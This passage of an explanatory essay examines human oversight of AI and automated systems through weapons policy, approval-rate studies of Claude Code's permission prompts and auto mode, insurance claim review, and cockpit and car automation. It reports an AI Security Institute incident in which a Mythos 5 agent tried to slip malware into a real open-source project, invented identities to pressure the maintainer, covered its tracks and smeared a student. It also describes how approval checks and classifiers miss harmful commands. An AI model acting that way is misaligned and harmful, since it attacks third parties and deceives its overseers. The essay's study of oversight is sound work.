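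The Pentagon's distinction between a group and a class carries over quite well. "Old test data" is a class, so a plan to delete it leaves the agent to decide what belongs in it, as the Harpy selects which radar to attack. A plan that names two tables to delete is closer to the AMRAAM, because the developer has already chosen what the agent will delete, even though it may run every command unwatched. She can therefore reduce the agent's freedom considerably by reading one line of the plan more carefully, without approving any more commands.

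A named target can also change, as the tank formation did. The table called "test_orders" might turn out to feed a live sales report, which neither the developer nor the agent knew when they agreed on the plan. Under a rule like the directive's, the agent would stop and send a permission prompt, which is a request for a yes or no before it takes a particular action. The drone swarm may have no radio link while its targets are escaping, but the agent can nearly always reach the developer, and the table will still be there when she replies. There is therefore much less excuse for letting the agent continue without asking.

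DiNapoli expects the difficulty to grow as AI becomes more general. Cruise control has one job, so people at least have a natural place to start drawing a loop. If the same AI also parks and steers the car, it isn't obvious which system investigators should examine after an accident. An agent that writes code, sends email and pays invoices in one afternoon raises the same question repeatedly.

### The dispute of 2026

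In early 2026 these questions became a political fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) traces the dispute to contracts of up to $200 million each that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The Pentagon later asked the companies to allow their systems to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

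On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar the department's contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued on March 9, and a federal court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for a stay. According to the Research Service, that denial undid the injunction.

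The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon. It was already using Anthropic's models at an earlier stage, for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic's refusal covered weapons that act without a human, so it did not apply to these uses.

The directive has the same gap, because it applies only to weapons. DiNapoli's example is an American military demonstration in 2020, in which TITAN combined data from many sources into targeting information, Prometheus recognised threats and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. None of the three is a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover them. If an officer then selects the target that the software found, the weapon at the end of the chain counts as semi-autonomous, however much the software did beforehand. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*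 (2026) would close this gap by treating the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It also told agencies to ensure that no company could block or disable an AI system the military relies on. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

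The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines loosely as people being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. Somebody on the loop can do this, but arguably so can the shop owner who discovers at the end of the month that refunds have doubled. The memorandum also rescinded its 2024 predecessor and "associated guidance". This guidance seems to include the framework in which the previous administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, although the Pentagon had made the same promise separately in 2022.

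Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week later that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the new version would prevent such incidents with autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations, though the directive leaves out the software that makes those recommendations.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its own text on June 10, as part of its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons while making the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" somewhat more specific. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safes for manual control, and record how they selected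 targets. The text would also set up a database of failures and near misses and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Requiring a way to intervene goes further than the current directive, under which only operator-supervised systems need one by definition. A drone that nobody could call back after launch would seem to fail the committee's test, even if someone had considered the launch carefully. In effect, the text would require a design that allows a human to be on the loop, but would not require anyone to supervise the system.

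The 90 days ran out on September 3. By early December no public report had appeared that the Pentagon had issued the update, so people outside can't tell whether it exists or what it changes. The Pentagon has to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but not the public. It has moved faster on the weapons themselves. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a plan dated November 30 for a new military command for drones and other unmanned systems, which should begin operating by October 2027. The milestones she lists include dates for nominating its commander and consulting Congress, but none for the directive.

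### Replace the loop or tighten the categories

DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon should stop using the loop to judge AI altogether, partly because of the boundary problem and partly because the loop sets no standard for what the person does. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as someone who studies the target. DiNapoli borrows a list of nine roles that a person may have in an automated process from the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The phrase "human in the loop" covers all nine, from correcting errors to being a "warm body" whose job somebody wanted to preserve.

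Another objection is that the loop draws attention to whoever was at the controls when things went wrong, and away from the people who designed the system. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. While the ship was in backup manual mode, the software let other steering stations take control without the helm's agreement. When the steering shifted by accident, the crew lost track of who had it. The Navy charged the captain and a chief petty officer, while the designers faced no known consequences.

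DiNapoli's replacement is "meaningful human control", a term that entered the international debate on weapons in 2014. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, counts 42 states that endorsed it in a joint statement in September 2025. The United States has repeatedly rejected it. DiNapoli thinks the Americans have read "control" too narrowly, to mean manual operation, and already apply something like the standard piecemeal. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human keeps the ability to understand and shape the system's outcomes.

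Heather Roff and Richard Moyes proposed a fuller version in 2016 for Article 36, a British disarmament group. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Engineers have to provide the predictable technology long before an attack, and accountability comes afterwards. The main advantage of this version over the loop is therefore that it covers the designers of the destroyer's steering system as well as the ship's crew.

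"Meaningful" is no better defined than "loop". Tan finds "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and DiNapoli concedes that states have not agreed on a definition. If nobody can call back the Harpy, a drone that has existed for more than thirty years, once it is in the air, it fails Roff and Moyes's definition. It also fails the 2014 definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, which requires a rapid way to abort an attack. But it could pass the 2015 definition from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which requires informed operators and a well-tested weapon but no ability to intervene. It probably meets DiNapoli's own definition too, if the person who launches it knows what radars are in the area, since he thinks that requiring intervention is too strict and out of step with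 what states already do. Governments could therefore all sign a treaty on meaningful human control and still disagree about whether the Harpy complies.

Tan would keep the Pentagon's categories but have the update state how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined and where AI that plans and recommends attacks belongs. This is less ambitious than DiNapoli's proposal, but it deals with the boundary problem more directly. If a rule names the decision that counts, two people who look at the same weapon have a fair chance of giving it the same position on the scale. They would have more to argue about under "understand and shape", and an inspector can't test understanding by taking a person away from the system.

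Clearer categories would not help, though, with the officer who accepts every target on a list without reading it. He has selected each target, so his weapon is semi-autonomous under any version of the definitions that Tan suggests. DiNapoli's definition at least gives an investigator grounds to object, because the officer doesn't understand what he is approving. The Pentagon could use categories to specify which decision needs a person, and a standard of control to specify what that person must know and be able to do. Similarly, the company could require a human to choose what the coding agent deletes, and to look at what is in the tables first.

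## In the loop: how often approval stops a harmful action

We can measure how well an approval step protects against harm by its catch rate, the share of harmful outputs it stops, whether a human or a machine does the checking. Suppose the refund agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a month and 20 of them are mistakes. A clerk who refuses 15 of those 20 has a catch rate of 75%, and a clerk who approves everything has a catch rate of zero.

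A human's nominal position is the place on the scale that a design, rule or contract assigns to them, and their effective position is the place that matches what they do in practice. The shop has put both clerks nominally in the loop. But the clerk who approves everything is effectively out of the loop, because replacing him with a script that clicks "approve" would change nothing.

### What an approver needs

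Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions under which a person overseeing an AI system can reduce its risks. She needs causal power, meaning that something she can do would change the outcome. She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what would avert it. She needs the self-control to choose an action and follow it through, which an exhausted person often lacks. She also needs fitting intentions, because someone who meets the other three conditions but doesn't care will still let the harm happen. On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and she also needs the fourth to be an effective overseer.

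Someone who approves actions one at a time needs to see the relevant facts, be able to judge them, have the time and attention to do so, and be free to refuse.

A person can easily seem free to refuse when they are not. Sterz and colleagues call a choice a "pseudo-option" if it only seems to influence the system, like pressing a broken stop button or objecting in an office where nobody acts on objections. Halting a whole production line is unattractive, but it is a real option because the line does stop. An employee who must file a report every time she overrides the system is an intermediate case. Sterz and colleagues suggest that, although she can override an output, she may let it through if she thinks she could not justify overriding it.

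They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately don't specify how much is enough, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different amounts. Their account therefore helps explain why a check fails but is not much use for predicting how often checks fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a later framework for research on oversight, judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which researchers can at least try to measure.

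### Testing a permission prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works partly by running shell commands, which are text instructions to a computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, when the company introduced an automated check for the agent in early 2026, the agent still asked the user by default before every file write and shell command. The user saw the command and clicked yes or no.

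The user can stop a command by clicking no at the approval prompt. She can also give up that power by clicking "don't ask again", and many users do.

Seeing the relevant facts is much harder. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes the standard command, but what it deletes depends on a file of build instructions inside the project. In one project the command clears a folder of temporary files, and in another it also wipes the source code and its whole history. The approval prompt is identical in both. A developer who wrote the build file may know which project she is in, but one who downloaded it yesterday can't tell from the prompt.

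Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters for automated approvers. They built 102 tasks in which a tool the user wants to run secretly deletes or overwrites an important file, and gave each task a harmless twin with the same request and command. With six existing safety systems, most of which judge the text of a request or command, harm occurred in 35% to 94% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed container and gives the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and only 1.0% of the harmless twins were blocked. Caper's approver is an AI model, so the experiment doesn't measure human judgement, but it supports the point about facts because the approver did far better once it could see what the command had done.

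The user can take as long as she wants to read each approval prompt, but the agent waits while she reads. Her attention is a bigger problem, since the prompts may come dozens or hundreds of times a day, usually while she is doing other work.

The developer's intentions are also mixed. Sterz and colleagues warn about overseers who also need a system's results, such as a hiring manager who must both guard against unfair rankings and fill the post with the best candidate. The developer is likewise both the safety reviewer and the person who wants the website finished by five o'clock.

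### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. (An earlier figure, which Wu and colleagues cite, was 93%.) Some of this is probably rubber-stamping, but we can't tell how much from the approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. Measuring how often reviewers catch dangerous commands requires knowing which commands are dangerous, and the easiest way to know is to plant them.

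*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), published on August 7, 2026, describes an experiment that tested whether people approve dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command could not do any damage.

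The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs and blocks those it flags as risky. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures are enough to calculate how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
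| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring both the machine and the person to agree would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but the person would have faced a prompt at every step.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The natural explanation is that people stop reading prompts that have always been harmless. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to plant the command, so part of the decline could also come from which testers reached 50 prompts. Someone who clicks through everything gets there sooner than someone who reads.

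The setting may have made people look worse at reviewing commands than they are. The testers were not working on their own code, and someone who could lose her own database presumably reads more carefully than someone paid by the session. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted command was obviously dangerous. If the harm had been hidden in a build file, as in Wu and colleagues' example, the prompt would have shown no sign of it. It isn't obvious whether these effects together make the measured rate too high or too low. I would be surprised if the true rate for ordinary developers were 80%, but the experiment can't rule out 30%.

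Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. It had decided to make auto mode the default, and it published the study to justify that decision. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and small choices in the study's design are unlikely to explain a gap of 13.6% against 89%. The choice of dangerous commands matters more, because a classifier does best on the kind of danger its makers anticipated.

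### What developers do on their own machines

Anthropic's data on ordinary use ease the worry about artificial tasks, because these users are working on real projects. They reject 3% of prompts for individual commands but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The same people do push back when they can answer the question. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, and is about what the developer wants. But the 39% doesn't measure how often developers catch harmful actions, since they may reject a plan over a preference such as the colour scheme.

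This is a problem for safety because a plan to delete "old test data" leaves the agent to choose which data to delete, and those choices appear in the individual commands, which developers approve with little scrutiny.

Many users don't see the commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Some of these rules allow any command, and others allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. These users may still be nominally in the loop, because the product was designed to ask them, but they are no longer in the loop for the commands their rules cover.

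Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" starts at roughly the level of deleting rows from a live database.

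This is weaker evidence than the experiment. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the pipeline flags each kind. If it flagged 10 per 1,000 auto mode sessions and 2 per 1,000 manual ones, serious harm would occur in about 0.24 per 1,000 auto mode sessions and 0.13 per 1,000 manual ones, and the ranking would reverse. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates. The sample also came only from accounts that agreed to share their data, and users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred one of the two. Nobody reports how often the grading model was wrong.

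### The check that replaced the click

An automated approver's catch rate, like a person's, depends on the kind of harmful action. Auto mode stopped 89% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment. After Anthropic strengthened it, it stopped 93% of synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic had earlier reported that it stopped 83% of real actions in which the agent did more than the user wanted. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions on tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear, partly because agents could do the damage through file edits that the classifier never reviewed.

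Willison (2026), in his own post on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts the main finding and agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he points out that the check still missed 11% and wants independent confirmation. He gives the example of a malicious software package that might get past the check because its instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The command looks routine, and the harm is inside the package. Caper tries to close this gap by cutting off the network, but many real tasks need network access.

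Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14. It has since become the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A developer who accepts the default is therefore no longer in the loop for most commands. Human involvement has fallen, but by Anthropic's figures the share of dangerous commands stopped has risen from about one in seven to about nine in ten. Whether total harm also falls depends on how much more the agents do when most commands no longer need approval.

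If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These reviews differ from the situation in which people had a catch rate of 13.6%. A developer who gets one question about the production database, and knows why she is getting it, is in a better position to catch a harmful action than someone at her fifty-first prompt of the afternoon. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps.

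### Fifty denials in ten seconds

Coding is an unusually good place to measure how well approval works, because a tester can plant a harmful command and count how often people reject it. In other fields, the evidence is usually how long people took to decide.

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. A computer checks whether the illness on a claim is on Cigna's list of those that justify the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. The doctor is in the loop because many states require one to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

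In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that it took ten seconds to do 50. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. Cigna sent the doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which gave them no incentive to spend longer on each case.

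Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient lost care, since reviews came after treatment. Patients have sued. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and signed a denial if they agreed. Cigna (2025) also denies, in its answer to the complaint, that PxDx is an "algorithm". The plaintiffs say the doctors superficially rubber-stamped whole batches. A judge has dismissed one of the plaintiffs' three legal claims and let parts of the other two proceed. By August 2026 the two sides had exchanged most of their documents,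 according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the court had not yet decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action.

Cigna's defence depends more on the list being right than on how long doctors spend on each claim. If the only question is whether a code appears on the list, a doctor can answer it very quickly, and a computer could answer it without a doctor. But if the list is wrong about a patient, a doctor who considers only the same information will be wrong too.

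This seems to have happened to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover as not medically necessary, although the test had found a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, but he would have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor presumably took longer than 1.2 seconds and still reached the wrong answer. Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 denials were mistakes or how many the doctors refused to sign, so the catch rate is unknown.

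### Twenty seconds

A similar dispute about much graver decisions began in April 2024, when +972 Magazine published *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. It describes an AI system of that name that the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One source said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and that he would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

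According to sources summarized by Fortune (2024), which did not verify their account, Lavender listed up to 37,000 people and was about 90% accurate. If both numbers are right, up to about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though not everyone listed was attacked. Checking that the target is a man would catch cases where the system had marked a woman. But even a perfectly attentive officer doing only this check would miss the most important mistake, which is marking a man who is not a militant.

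The Israeli military (IDF) disputes nearly all of this. It told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that what the reports call Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The two accounts disagree partly about fact, namely whether the system marked suspects. Their descriptions of the review could both be accurate, because the military describes what its directives require, which is the nominal position, while the unnamed officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the accounts, considers the view that Lavender was only a preliminary step. If so, the 20 seconds may not have been the real check, and other people would have examined the target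 later. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. The evidence supports a serious allegation about these officers' effective position but doesn't settle it.

### A refusal that worked

In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents built on several of them. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions.

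In the most serious case, an agent proposed adding malicious code to a real open-source project. Anyone may suggest a change to such a project, but it takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer is in the loop. The agent researched the people who ran the project and invented several identities to press for approval, but the maintainer refused.

The maintainer had help from a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had warned that the proposed change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which cites Reuters. The agent then tried to cover its tracks and to discredit the student from a second account. AISI reports that a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

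This review had most of what the permission prompt lacked. The maintainer had one proposed change to consider, in their own project, with no agent waiting for an answer and nobody needing the change by five o'clock. Somebody also looked at what the code did instead of at its description, much as Caper does. The review succeeded even though the agent was actively working against it, which neither Cigna's software nor a mistaken refund agent does.

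This is still only one case, so it doesn't show how often approval stops a harmful action. The student was a volunteer who happened to look, and no rule of the project or of AISI's test required anyone to. Nobody at the institute approved the agents' individual actions, and it learned of the attack when its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Without the student, a busy maintainer with a hundred proposed changes to review might well have accepted this one.

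## On the loop: how often a supervisor intervenes in time

The maintainer who refused the malicious code could have thought about it all week, because the change had no effect until somebody accepted it. A person on the loop works to a deadline. Her veto only works if she notices the bad action, understands that it is bad, decides to stop it and gives the command before the effect becomes irreversible. Each step takes time, so a veto has a time budget:

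notice + understand + decide + act ≤ time until the effect is irreversible

The left side depends on the person and what her screen shows, and the right side on the system and what it is acting on. The right side is measured from the moment she could first have seen that something was wrong.

### The budget in seconds

Suppose a battery of defensive missiles detects an object 60 kilometres away, apparently heading for it at one kilometre a second. (The numbers are invented.) The object would arrive in 60 seconds. The battery has to hit it at least 10 kilometres out, so by second 50, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, so it must launch by second 40. The computer spends the first 10 seconds tracking the object and classifying it as an enemy missile. The supervisor has the remaining 30 seconds to stop the launch.

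A coding agent can leave a supervisor far less time to intervene. For example, its command to delete a database table might finish in one second.

| Step | Battery, checking the screen | Battery, also calling by radio | Coding agent, watching the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 s | 5 s | 3 s |
| Understand | 12 s | 32 s | 5 s |
| Decide | 5 s | 5 s | 1 s |
| Act | 3 s | 3 s | 1 s |
| Time needed | 25 s | 45 s | 10 s |
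| Time available | 30 s | 30 s | 1 s |

The battery's supervisor has just enough time to veto if everything she needs is on the screen. If she has to ask another unit whether a friendly aircraft is in the area, she is 15 seconds late. If two objects appear together, she is also late for the second, because she only starts on it after 25 seconds. A friendly jet flies much more slowly than one kilometre a second, but that gives her no extra time, because the countdown depends on how the computer has classified the object. She can't veto whenever she is unsure, because if the object is a real missile, it will hit the battery.

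The developer is watching and has a stop button, but she would react far too late to stop the deletion. She could prevent it only by foreseeing it, perhaps because the agent mentioned two steps earlier that it would clean up old data.

Giving a supervisor more time is often easier than making her faster. If the company keeps nightly backups for a week, the developer has a week to discover the deletion, and loses only the data added since the last backup. If the agent waits 30 seconds before any destructive command, she has time to read it. Neither helps with an email that has already reached a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions were irreversible. The estimate is rough, because an AI model judged each action from its context without seeing what the customer's wider system did next. If it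 is about right, most mistakes by agents leave plenty of time for a correction, as long as somebody checks for them.

A supervisor can also have too little time for each case when every deadline is generous. In the shop where each refund waits ten minutes before it goes out, a clerk who watches 5,000 refunds over an eight-hour day has less than six seconds for each.

The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) compares today's systems with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American nuclear attack to be a false alarm. By its account, Petrov had 30 minutes, whereas automated systems now decide in milliseconds. It also warns that people who supervise such systems get bored and stop paying attention, which would lengthen every step on the left side of the budget.

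### People who only watch

Engineers have studied that worry for decades as the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". People who monitor an automated process instead of controlling it become slower to notice failures and worse at understanding them, and eventually lose the skill to do the job by hand. The name is confusing here because these people are usually on the loop, meaning they are watching and could intervene.

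Supervisors may intervene too late partly because automation can hide the first signs of trouble. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot noticed nothing until the autopilot could no longer cope. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

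Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris ran one of the early experiments on the problem in 1995. Participants made decisions in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. The experiment compared five arrangements: the person did everything, the program gave advice, the program acted once the person agreed, the program acted unless the person vetoed, or the program did everything. Then the program failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

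People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They also understood less of the situation, although they had taken in the basic facts roughly as well as the others. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from actively working something out to passively following an answer they were given. The intermediate arrangements reduced the loss. This matters for the veto because the loss is in the "understand" step, and a louder alarm speeds up only the "notice" step.

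Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation on 30 students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In some of the ten-minute trials, the computer handed control back at three random moments, for a minute each time. In normal running, the students did best when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. Help with choosing the strategy slowed them down. They missed the most boxes with no automation. In the fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered better from failures when they had kept some part in carrying out the actions.

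These are games with students, and the failures came every few minutes, but the pattern holds up across experiments. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of research on flight decks, reports a 2014 analysis of 18 automation studies by Onnasch and colleagues. They compared the effect of automation to felling trees ("the higher they are, the further they fall"), because more automation improved performance and reduced workload but also reduced people's awareness of the situation and their manual skill.

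Supervisors seem to miss far more automation failures when they have other tasks to do. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Participants who checked an engine display by hand noticed over 70% of the faults. When automation checked the display while they did two other flight tasks, they noticed far fewer of the faults that the automation missed. This drop disappeared when watching the automation was their only job.

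But the mind of a supervisor with nothing else to do can wander. Gouraud and colleagues also report a study in which airline pilots flew a simulated approach. The more the automation did, the more the pilots thought about unrelated things when they could have been planning the rest of the flight.

### Taking back the wheel

Cars that drive themselves part of the time have let researchers measure directly how long a supervisor needs to take over. In a 2013 simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, an automated car asked the driver to take over either five or seven seconds before it reached an obstacle. Drivers could take control within a couple of seconds in both cases. With five seconds' warning they took over in time but drove worse, braking more often and having less time to check their blind spots.

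Later work suggests that such tests, in which something is about to go wrong, make people seem quicker than they usually are. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those occupied with another task tended to take longer. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. A system that allows only enough time for the typical driver will not give the slowest drivers enough time to take over.

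All these drivers got a request to take over. The supervisor of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, got one only a fifth of a second before the crash. On the evening of March 18, 2018, the car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The supervisor, an Uber employee, was on the loop because she sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong.

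According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so failed to predict her path. It detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point to prevent hard braking at false alarms, and the warning sounded after the pause. The operator had been looking down at a television show streaming on her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

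At that speed, a car braking hard needs about 27 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds without braking. So from the moment the sensors registered Herzberg, a person had roughly four seconds to notice, understand, decide and move a foot. An attentive driver can usually do that in about two seconds, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The warning came more than a second too late for braking to stop the car.

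Uber's designers had relied on the operator to make up for the software's weaknesses. They had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test system was driving, and a few months earlier the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor supervision of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

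### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Schmitt and Thurnher cited the Patriot among air-defence systems with a human on the loop. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three aircrew. They also tracked another American fighter by mistake, and its pilot attacked the radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign, so two of the eleven targets they hit would have been friendly aircraft.

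Britain's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile attacking the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they launched. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. By this account the crew gave the order to fire, so they were formally in the loop, but they had to judge the computer's conclusion under time pressure, much as a supervisor with a veto would. MIT Technology Review reports that a Patriot shows its conclusions to the crew as icons on a screen. The icon for a hostile missile looks the same whether the computer is right or wrong.

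The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated the losses. According to SpaceNews, it found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also worked badly, and the batteries could not combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

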